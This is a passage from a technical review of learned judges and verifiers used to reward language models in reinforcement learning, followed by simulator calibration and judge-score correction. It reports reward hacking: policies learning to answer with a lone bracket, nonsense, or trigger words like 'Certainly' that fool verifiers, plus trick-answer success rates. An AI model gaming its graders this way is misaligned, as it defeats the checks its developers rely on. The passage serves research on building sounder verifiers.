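A policy trained with a judge that had learned from the checker reasoned better than one trained on the checker directly. The judge in the third row started from an ordinary pretrained model, and the only human reasoning added after that was five worked examples in the policy's prompt. The judge in the fifth row started from weights already tuned on human solutions, so it is less clear that it learned its judgment from the checker. The figures in the last column are imprecise because they rest on 200 problems per policy and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error and 22.8% if one was enough.

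Uesato and colleagues also tried a rule that grades individual steps by matching the results of intermediate calculations. The judge trained on those labels chose a wrong final answer for 15.9% of problems, compared with 14.8% for the outcome-trained judge. A more detailed rule does not necessarily produce a better judge, perhaps because this one penalizes correct steps that use an unusual method.

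### Harder problems and luckier answers

The strongest contrary evidence comes from MATH, a collection of competition problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compares judges trained on the same solutions but with different labels: step labels from a large judge, one verdict per solution from that same judge, or verdicts from an answer checker. Each judge then picked the solution it rated best out of 500 for each problem. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, and the answer checker's verdicts gave the worst.

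In the middle condition, the large judge gives one verdict per solution, as the checker does, but it can reject a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. Part of the checker's disadvantage therefore seems to come from accepting such answers, a problem that *Let's Verify Step by Step* says MATH arguably over-emphasises. The rest comes from not showing where a solution fails. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), the best model trained on human step labels solved 78% of the test problems.

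These results are compatible with those of Uesato and colleagues, who warned that their finding might depend on the subject. Their finding requires that wrong reasoning rarely reaches the right answer and that the judge has difficulty computing the answer without the steps. Neither condition always holds. A bad argument about a yes-or-no question reaches the right answer about half the time, so a judge trained on outcomes would learn to score it about 0.5. A judge that can solve the problem unaided can predict the checker's verdict from the final answer alone, and would give full marks to a flawed solution that reaches the right answer. On easy problems, a stronger judge may therefore reproduce the checker's blind spot more closely.

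In a study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, the model was supposed to find a general rule in a logic task, but the checker tested only whether it labeled the given examples correctly. After training on that checker, one model took the shortcut of listing the labels on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, the main public collection of human step labels, are wrong. In another study, a policy lost 43% of the reward it had gained from a step-level judge when researchers rephrased the policy's answers, so the judge had been rewarding style as well as logic. *FindTheFlaws* says nobody knows whether step-level training carries over from mathematics to medicine or law, where errors are less clear-cut.

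### Right answers that the rules reject

A judge trained on the rules' verdicts would probably accept few of the correct answers that the rules reject for their unexpected form. If the rules always reject 45° when the reference is π/4, the judge learns to reject it too, just as the radiology students learned to miss wordings that their teacher always missed. The verifiers that do accept such answers have other sources of knowledge.

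Huang and colleagues tested several on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The table gives averages over four mathematics collections.

| Verifier | Training as a verifier | Right answers recovered | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 49% | 68% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | GPT-4o's verdicts | 62% | 73% |
| xVerify-3B | Labelled verdicts | 78% | 90% |
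| general-verifier, 1.5B | Labelled verdicts | 86% | 90% |

The second verifier is the first one after further training. GPT-4o judged a set of answers, the first verifier wrote its own assessments of them, and Huang and colleagues trained it on about 20,000 assessments that reached GPT-4o's conclusion. GPT-4o also supplied the test labels, so the test can't detect errors that the verifier shares with GPT-4o. These are probably few, because human annotators agreed closely with GPT-4o. Since the second verifier was trained on GPT-4o's judgments rather than a rule-based grader's, its results don't show what a model trained on a rule-based grader would learn. The results of the last two verifiers, which are ready-made, don't show this either.

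The choice of verifier matters more when answers take more complicated forms. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built Principia, a training collection whose answers are equations, matrices, sets and similar objects. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of three verifiers, once on Principia and once on DeepScaleR, a collection with mostly short answers. Before training, the model's average benchmark score was 13.3.

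| Verifier | Agreement with people | Score after DeepScaleR | Score after Principia |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 6% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier | 83% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

GPT-OSS-120B is a general language model that followed a written instruction, with no special training as a verifier. It may have had an advantage on Principia because it also produced the reference answers by majority vote.

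Aggarwal and colleagues measured the 6% agreement on 168 cases chosen because math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about them, so it doesn't mean that the rules are nearly always wrong. o3 was right in 94% of these cases. They show that, on complicated answers, the rules can both accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. The reported precision and recall imply that math-verify accepted 93 of the 168 answers, and that 88 of those were wrong.

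More surprisingly, the policy trained with general-verifier ended below its starting point. The same calculation gives about 14 wrong acceptances for general-verifier and 2 for GPT-OSS-120B, while both accepted over 90% of the right answers. Even on these difficult cases, general-verifier's J is well above zero, so random errors of that size should only have slowed learning. The policy probably learned to give answers that the verifier wrongly accepts, although Aggarwal and colleagues didn't establish this. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the same verifier improved on the rules, but it reviewed only answers that the rules had rejected, and most of the answers were simpler.

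### Graders of code

Unit tests often accept wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that success rates on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, fell by up to 19% to 29% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses repairs to real software, an automated attacker found, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, a wrong repair that passed the tests. Tests can also be too strict. In the same study, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to fix these gaps were defective and rejected even the reference repair.

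A learned grader trained on test results reads a program and predicts whether it will pass, without running it. Its best prediction is the share of similar programs that pass. Suppose an otherwise correct program crashes when its input is an empty list. If no test in the collection uses an empty list, such programs always pass, and the grader learns to ignore the crash. If the tests for 30% of problems include an empty list, and nothing in a problem shows which ones do, the grader gives these programs about 0.7. It lowers their scores even on problems whose tests they would pass, much as the arithmetic judge marked down lucky answers. The grader can therefore compensate when only some problems' tests miss an error, but it inherits the omission when they all do.

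Over-strict tests have the opposite effect. If a fifth of them require an error message that the problem never mentions, a correct program that words the message differently scores about 0.8, and the grader learns to give higher scores to programs with the usual wording.

These predictions follow from the algebra. The evidence on code in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes mainly from policies trained directly on tests, without a learned grader. In one such study, weak tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on held-out tests almost unchanged. The weak tests had accepted 15.3% of the programs that a stricter set rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the stricter tests had also rejected correct ones.

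### Why an accurate judge can be easy to exploit

A judge's accuracy on fixed data is an average over answers collected in advance. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common among those the judge receives, so an error that was rare in the fixed data can become the usual case.

Suppose a policy that solves 30% of its problems is trained with one of two judges. Judge A rejects a tenth of correct answers at random. Judge B is right about all ordinary answers but accepts a single opening bracket, which the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. At the start of training, A is wrong about 3% of answers and B about 0.01%. Under A, no answer has a higher average reward than a correct solution. Under B, a bracket always gets a reward of 1, while an attempt to solve the problem gets 0.3 on average, so brackets become more common until B is wrong about nearly every answer.

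Controlled experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey show this pattern. When a checker for arithmetic tasks accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because it brought too little extra reward. By contrast, flipping the rewards for a random 40% of questions lowered another model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Flipping a random 30%, however, caused Llama-3.1-8B to collapse.

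Huang and colleagues saw the same thing happen without a planted trigger. After about 450 training steps with R1-Distill-Verifier, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or with long stretches of nonsense. Its best average score was 55.6, hardly better than the 55.0 reached with rules alone. The version of the verifier that had not been fine-tuned was less accurate on fixed data, but the policy trained with it reached 57.3 and did not exploit it.

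They then tried 13 kinds of trick answer on 471 problems. Fine-tuning had raised the success rate of misleading openings from 21.7% to 35.0%, and that of empty symbols from 23.6% to 29.5%. The rate for nonsense text had fallen from 20.8% to 10.6%, even though it was one of the two tricks that the policy exploited. Such tests reveal weaknesses but don't reliably predict which ones a policy will exploit.

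Gaps in the training data probably explain part of the problem. The fine-tuning data came from a capable model's real attempts, which would rarely if ever include a lone bracket. A verifier trained on rule-based verdicts could have the same gap. The rules always reject a lone bracket because it doesn't match the reference answer, but a verifier trained only on ordinary answers might accept it. Distillation can therefore add an exploitable error that the rules don't have.

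Whether a verifier writes out its reasoning also affects how easily it is fooled. R1-Distill-Verifier writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and a trick answer can influence that reasoning. xVerify gives its verdict directly. The six kinds of trick that Huang and colleagues highlight fooled the 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify at most 1.1% of the time, and during training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

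A judge's accuracy on fixed data is still a rough guide to whether training with it will help. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But a judge's accuracy can change as the answers improve. One judge that worked without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

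### Reviewing the rules' rejections

Rules rarely accept a wrong answer when the expected answer is simple, and language models recover many right answers that rules reject. A mixed scheme uses both. The rules check every answer, and a language model reviews only the rejections. If the reviewer recovers a share r of the wrongly rejected answers and accepts a share a of the wrong ones, the combined rates are

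ρ⁻ (mixed) = ρ⁻ (rules) × (1 − r),

ρ⁺ (mixed) = ρ⁺ (rules) + (1 − ρ⁺ (rules)) × a.

If the rules reject 14% of correct answers (ρ⁻ = 0.14) and accept no wrong ones (ρ⁺ = 0), then J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is 0.86. A learned verifier that recovers 60% of the wrongly rejected answers (r = 0.6) but accepts 2% of the wrong ones (a = 0.02) raises J to about 0.92.

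Huang and colleagues reached their 57.3 with this scheme, using the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model as reviewer. On DeepScaleR, the review cut the share of correct answers that were rejected from 6.5% to 3.2% and added about a quarter to the training time. Working alone, the same model rejected 22.6% of correct answers, partly because it overthought simple cases.

In the mixed scheme, the learned verifier reviews only the answers that the rules reject. This review can only add acceptances, so it gives no protection against exploitation. For example, the rules reject an answer that is just a single bracket, and the learned verifier then reviews it. The R1-Distill-Verifier run that collapsed used this scheme.

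Cai and colleagues found that review alone was unreliable. They sent about a tenth of the rejections to TinyV, a small language model built for this purpose. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Rules | Language-model judge | Rules and review | Review and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
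| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Review without correction beat the rules for only one of the four policies. This may be partly because the model reviewed only a small share of rejections, so most wrongly rejected answers still received no reward. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points in the original TinyV study, which consulted the model whenever the rules rejected an answer.

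The correction in the last column uses the reviewed sample to estimate ρ⁻, then weights each accepted answer by ρ⁻ and each rejected one by ρ⁻ − 1. With ρ⁻ = 0.2 and ρ⁺ = 0.1, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one. On average, training pushes the policy away from wrong answers with strength J and has no net effect on right ones, even though the rules reject a fifth of them.

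The calculation again assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Cai and colleagues also simulated errors that depended on the answer's format, and the correction still helped. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction failed in a study where the reference answers were wrong in the same way as the policy's answers. They also report that nobody has tested it against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

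## How to find and correct an inherited omission

Testing a student on held-out cases labelled by the teacher can't reveal the teacher's omission, because a student that copies the omission perfectly gets a perfect score. A November 2026 audit of a learned simulator for a walking robot shows what can happen as a result.

### A simulator that almost never predicts a fall

The controller, or policy, of the four-legged robot ANYmal D can learn to walk using a neural network as a simulator. The network predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and joint commands, then uses that prediction as input for the next one, so the policy practises on predicted motion. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt one such system, the Robotic World Model, and trained it on the only recording its developers had released.

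The recording has 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of walking, and comes from a conventional physics simulator. The simulator can represent a fall, but the robot never falls in the recording, so this is a case of missing coverage. A network that always predicts "no fall" is right about every row, including the held-out ones.

Singh trained policies in three of the rebuilt simulators, where at most 0.2% of imagined episodes ended in a fall. In a separate physics model of the robot, the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes. The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80, so the physics model wasn't simply too hard. The imagined rewards were also misleading, since the failing policies earned 3.8 to 5.1, while a policy trained in the developers' released simulator earned 2.1 and fell in only 10% of physics episodes.

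The missing falls don't explain everything. When Singh gave the released simulator the true run-up to eight falls, it predicted none of them, yet policies trained in it could walk. The simulator had learned from far more data. It also has five predictors, and training penalises a policy for entering states where they disagree, which may have kept the policy close to familiar motion.

Adding falls to the data was not enough either. Singh generated 6 million steps in the physics model, a quarter of them from earlier policies, many of which fell often. The simulators trained on these steps predicted too many falls. In one of them, the developers' policy fell in 15.5% of imagined episodes. None of the policies trained in these simulators walked, which Singh attributes partly to badly scaled data and too little training.

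Lower prediction error did not guarantee better policies. Singh fine-tuned the released simulator on physics data and tested 18 copies. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. A better guide was to take a policy that could already walk and run it in each simulator. Two measures from these runs ranked the simulators in much the same order as how well their policies walked, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.79. But this check needs a working policy, and it may only measure how far each copy had moved from the released simulator.

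### Pairs that differ in one factor

If developers suspect that a student ignores a factor, they can change only that factor and compare the outputs. The student trained on the braking simulator returns 29 m for both dry and wet roads. Anyone who knows that rain affects braking distance can see the omission without measuring any real stops.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) applied this test to a language model that accepts or rejects answers. It kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the examples in the judge's prompt. Examples skewed towards "yes" raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos. An equal skew towards "no" left the judge close to the human consensus, so testing only that skew would have missed the effect.

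Pairs reveal only the factors that somebody thinks to vary. The size of a factor's effect can also depend on the rest of the case. By the braking formula, rain adds 22 m at 20 m/s but only 1.4 m at 5 m/s, so a student that ignores rain might look acceptable on a pair of slow stops. A student that does respond to a factor may still respond too weakly. The student trained partly on test-track labels returns 31 m for a wet road, which would pass a test that checks only for a difference but is 20 m too short.

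### Measurements where the teacher is weakest

Direct measurements show how large an error is, but a random sample can easily miss a rare error. Suppose an omission causes errors in 1% of cases. A random sample of 100 cases has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰). If developers can narrow the search to a tenth of all cases that still includes every error, the error rate there is 10%, and a random sample of 100 will include about ten errors.

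Inspecting the teacher is usually the best way to decide where to measure. Its source code shows which inputs and mechanisms it lacks, and a count of its training cases shows what it never covered. Singh read the data before training anything and found that the recording had no falls.

The student's own uncertainty is less reliable. In the released robot simulator, disagreement among the five predictors ranked errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated estimate. Both figures come from recordings of successful walking. If five students learn braking from the same simulator, they all predict 29 m for wet roads and show no disagreement.

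A targeted sample misses any omission outside the chosen region, and its average error can't be taken as the average for all cases. In the example, the sample's 10% error rate corresponds to 1% overall. Developers can correct the average by weighting each measured case by the inverse of its chance of selection, provided that every case had some chance. Getting measurements at all is often harder, because a teacher tends to be weak where instruments are scarce, such as the high mountains in the weather data.

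### Cases where student and teacher disagree

Checking where a model disagrees with its source takes little work, because both outputs already exist. GraphCast's disagreement with ERA5 revealed the warm mornings in Ethiopia. But deciding which of the two is wrong requires outside evidence.

Reviewing the cases where student and teacher disagree can't reveal an omission that the student has copied, and the more closely the student copies the teacher, the fewer disagreements there are to review. CheXpert++ and its rule-based teacher disagreed so rarely that a reviewer who read every disagreement would have seen almost none of the errors they shared.

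### Adding a discrepancy term

Once developers have measurements, they can continue training the student on them, as materials researchers did with measured formation energies. If they know what is missing, they can add it to the teacher, as the driving researchers did with new scoring rules. A third option keeps the model as it is and learns a correction to its output. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed the standard form in 2001:

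y = ρ·η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise.

Here y is a measurement, η is the simulator, x is its inputs and θ is its adjustable parameters. ρ rescales the simulator's output, and δ(x) is the discrepancy that remains. With ρ = 1, δ is reality minus simulator, so it has the opposite sign from the d used earlier. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) notes that ρ can be treated as one more parameter. The usual choice for δ is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that favours smooth ones. η can also stand for a student that replaces the simulator.

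The correction can depend only on recorded inputs. If the braking data don't include the weather, the best δ at 20 m/s is +4.4 m for every stop, wet or dry.

The fitted θ may not be the true physical value, and δ may not be the missing physics. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) show why with a simple machine. The simulator calculates the work produced by effort x as βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without losses. The true β is 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives the estimates of β from fitting the simulator without a discrepancy term, with standard deviations in brackets.

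| Range of effort measured | 11 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 (0) |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 (0) |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 measurements between 2 and 6, the true value lies 17 standard deviations from the estimate.

Adding the discrepancy term δ(x) removes the false certainty but doesn't identify β. At an effort of 2, the machine produces 1.18. A β of 0.65 predicts 1.30 and needs a δ of −0.12, while a β of 0.5 predicts 1.00 and needs a δ of +0.18. At every effort, each β has a δ that makes the prediction match the machine's true output exactly, so no number of measurements of y can show which β is correct without prior knowledge about the parameters or the discrepancy.

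We know beforehand that this machine loses nothing to friction at zero effort and that the loss grows as effort increases. O'Hagan therefore required δ and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and the slope to be negative at 0.5 and 1.5. The first two conditions make β equal to the slope of the real curve at zero, which is 0.65. With realistic assumptions of this kind, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value.

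The ambiguity matters less if the aim is only to correct predictions. In O'Hagan's example with data up to an effort of 4, a plain Gaussian process gave good predictions at 1.5, and they improved with more data. Predictions at 6 did not improve, because the data contain no information about δ there. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) reports that many still consider the 2001 framework the gold standard for prediction within the range of the data. It adds that assumptions about δ can affect the parameter estimates no matter how much data is collected.

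Recent methods state their assumptions as constraints. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) fix the average value that the discrepancy takes over chosen regions of the input when the parameters are at their true values. The default average is zero. They prove that this constraint, together with some further conditions, makes the parameters identifiable. In a test on mirrors for chip-making machines, their method was much better than existing methods at predicting behaviour at temperatures far above those in its data.

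The constraint has to be true, however, so the user has to know where the simulator is nearly right. For the simple machine, assuming that the discrepancy averages zero over efforts from 0 to 4 gives a β of 0.57, because friction makes the real discrepancy negative throughout that range. Over efforts from 0 to 0.5, where friction hardly matters, the same assumption gives 0.64.

### Inferring causes from a faulty simulator

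Scientists often use simulation-based inference, in which a network trains on simulated observations with known parameters and learns to estimate the parameters behind a new observation, with a range of uncertainty. If the simulator leaves something out, the network may give wrong estimates for real data, with too narrow a range of uncertainty.

Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration*, correct this with a small set of real observations whose parameters somebody has measured. Their method, RoPE, has two steps after the ordinary training:

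1. It fine-tunes the part of the network that summarises an observation, so that the summary of each real observation matches the average summary of simulations with the same parameters.
2. It matches a batch of new real observations to simulated ones by optimal transport, which looks for the pairing with the smallest total distance between summaries. The estimate for a real observation is a weighted mix of the estimates for its simulated matches.

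The team tested RoPE on four synthetic problems and two real devices. In one synthetic problem, the task is to infer a pendulum's frequency and amplitude, and the simulator leaves out the friction that affects the "real" pendulum. In one of the real devices, a camera photographs a coloured light through polarising filters, while the simulator draws only a hexagon of one colour. RoPE was the only method that narrowed the uncertainty on all six problems without becoming overconfident. With more measured examples, networks trained directly on them often matched or beat RoPE, though they tended to be overconfident. On the light problem, RoPE stayed ahead even with more than 1,000 measured examples.

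On three of the six problems, the matching step did about as well without fine-tuning, so most of the correction came from the unlabelled real observations. Fine-tuning mattered for the pendulum and the light, where the simulator's faults were larger. On the sixth problem, an epidemic model, the uncorrected network did best because the fault was too mild to matter.

RoPE assumes that, given the matching simulation, the real observation contains no further information about the parameters. This assumption stops the network from learning accidental patterns in a few measured cases, but it also prevents RoPE from using evidence that the simulator doesn't reproduce. For example, if a reflection in a real image reveals the filters' angle but the simulator doesn't render such reflections, RoPE ignores it. Wehenkel and colleagues acknowledge that this could limit RoPE when a simulator misses how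 the parameters affect the observations.

RoPE's matching step also needs many new observations at once. Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues (2025) developed a successor to remove that requirement in *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*. *MA-SBI* (2026), which proposes a competing method, rebuilt RoPE from its description and tested how well a classifier could tell RoPE's estimates from the correct ones. The classifier scored about 0.9 with 12 new observations and still 0.86 with 200, where 0.5 would mean it could not tell them apart.

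### Correcting a judge's average score

A much simpler correction is enough if developers only want to know how often a model's answers are right. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine predictions with a few trusted labels. For a judge that accepts or rejects answers,

corrected rate = judge's acceptance rate on the large set − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the labelled set,

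where acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0. This is a discrepancy term reduced to a single number.

Suppose a judge accepts 6,900 of 10,000 answers. People label another 200, chosen at random, and find 120 right and 80 wrong. The judge accepts 114 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, 138 in all. It overestimates the share of right answers by (138 − 120)/200, or 9 percentage points, so the corrected share is 69% − 9% = 60%.

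Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of this estimate and of several alternatives. Their formulas give these margins of error for the example:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 69% | ±0.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 60% | ±7.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±5.3 points |
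| PPI++ | 60% | ±5.0 points |

The judge alone gives a narrow margin of error around a wrong estimate. Prediction-powered inference is as precise as using about 330 human labels, so using the judge saves about 130 labels. Rogan–Gladen, an older method from medical testing, estimates the judge's two error rates and divides by the signal factor J. Because J is 0.65 here, the division magnifies the sampling error. PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, about 0.7 here, which falls towards zero if the judge is uninformative.

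The labelled answers have to be a random sample. If people label only the answers where the judge is weakest, the formula subtracts too much. Kluger (2026), in *An approach for reliably leveraging machine learning predictions in subsequent statistical analyses*, points to an extension for labels sampled at unequal rates. The method can also do worse than human labels alone when very few items are labelled, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15. In about 3.7 million simulated trials, the same paper found that tests with this correction kept their false alarm rates under control, even with several judge biases at once.

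The correction doesn't change any individual verdict. In the example, the judge wrongly accepts about 1,200 of the 10,000 answers and wrongly rejects about 300, before and after the correction. Subtracting 0.09 from each verdict turns 1 into 0.91 and 0 into −0.09, so the same answers still score higher. A policy trained on the corrected scores would have the same incentive to imitate the wrongly accepted answers. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* likewise found that balancing the examples in the prompt removed the inflation but left the judge unreliable on individual items.

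Correcting individual verdicts requires either a δ(x) that varies with the answer or further training on trusted labels. Both need enough examples of each kind of error, and the 200 labels here include only 24 wrong acceptances and 6 wrong rejections.

The 9-point correction also applies only to answers like the labelled ones. Suppose another model has learned to trigger the judge's mistakes, so that the judge accepts 80% of its answers although only 50% are right. Subtracting the old 9 points gives 71%, still 21 points too high. Developers need fresh labels for each model they compare, and again as a model's answers change during training.
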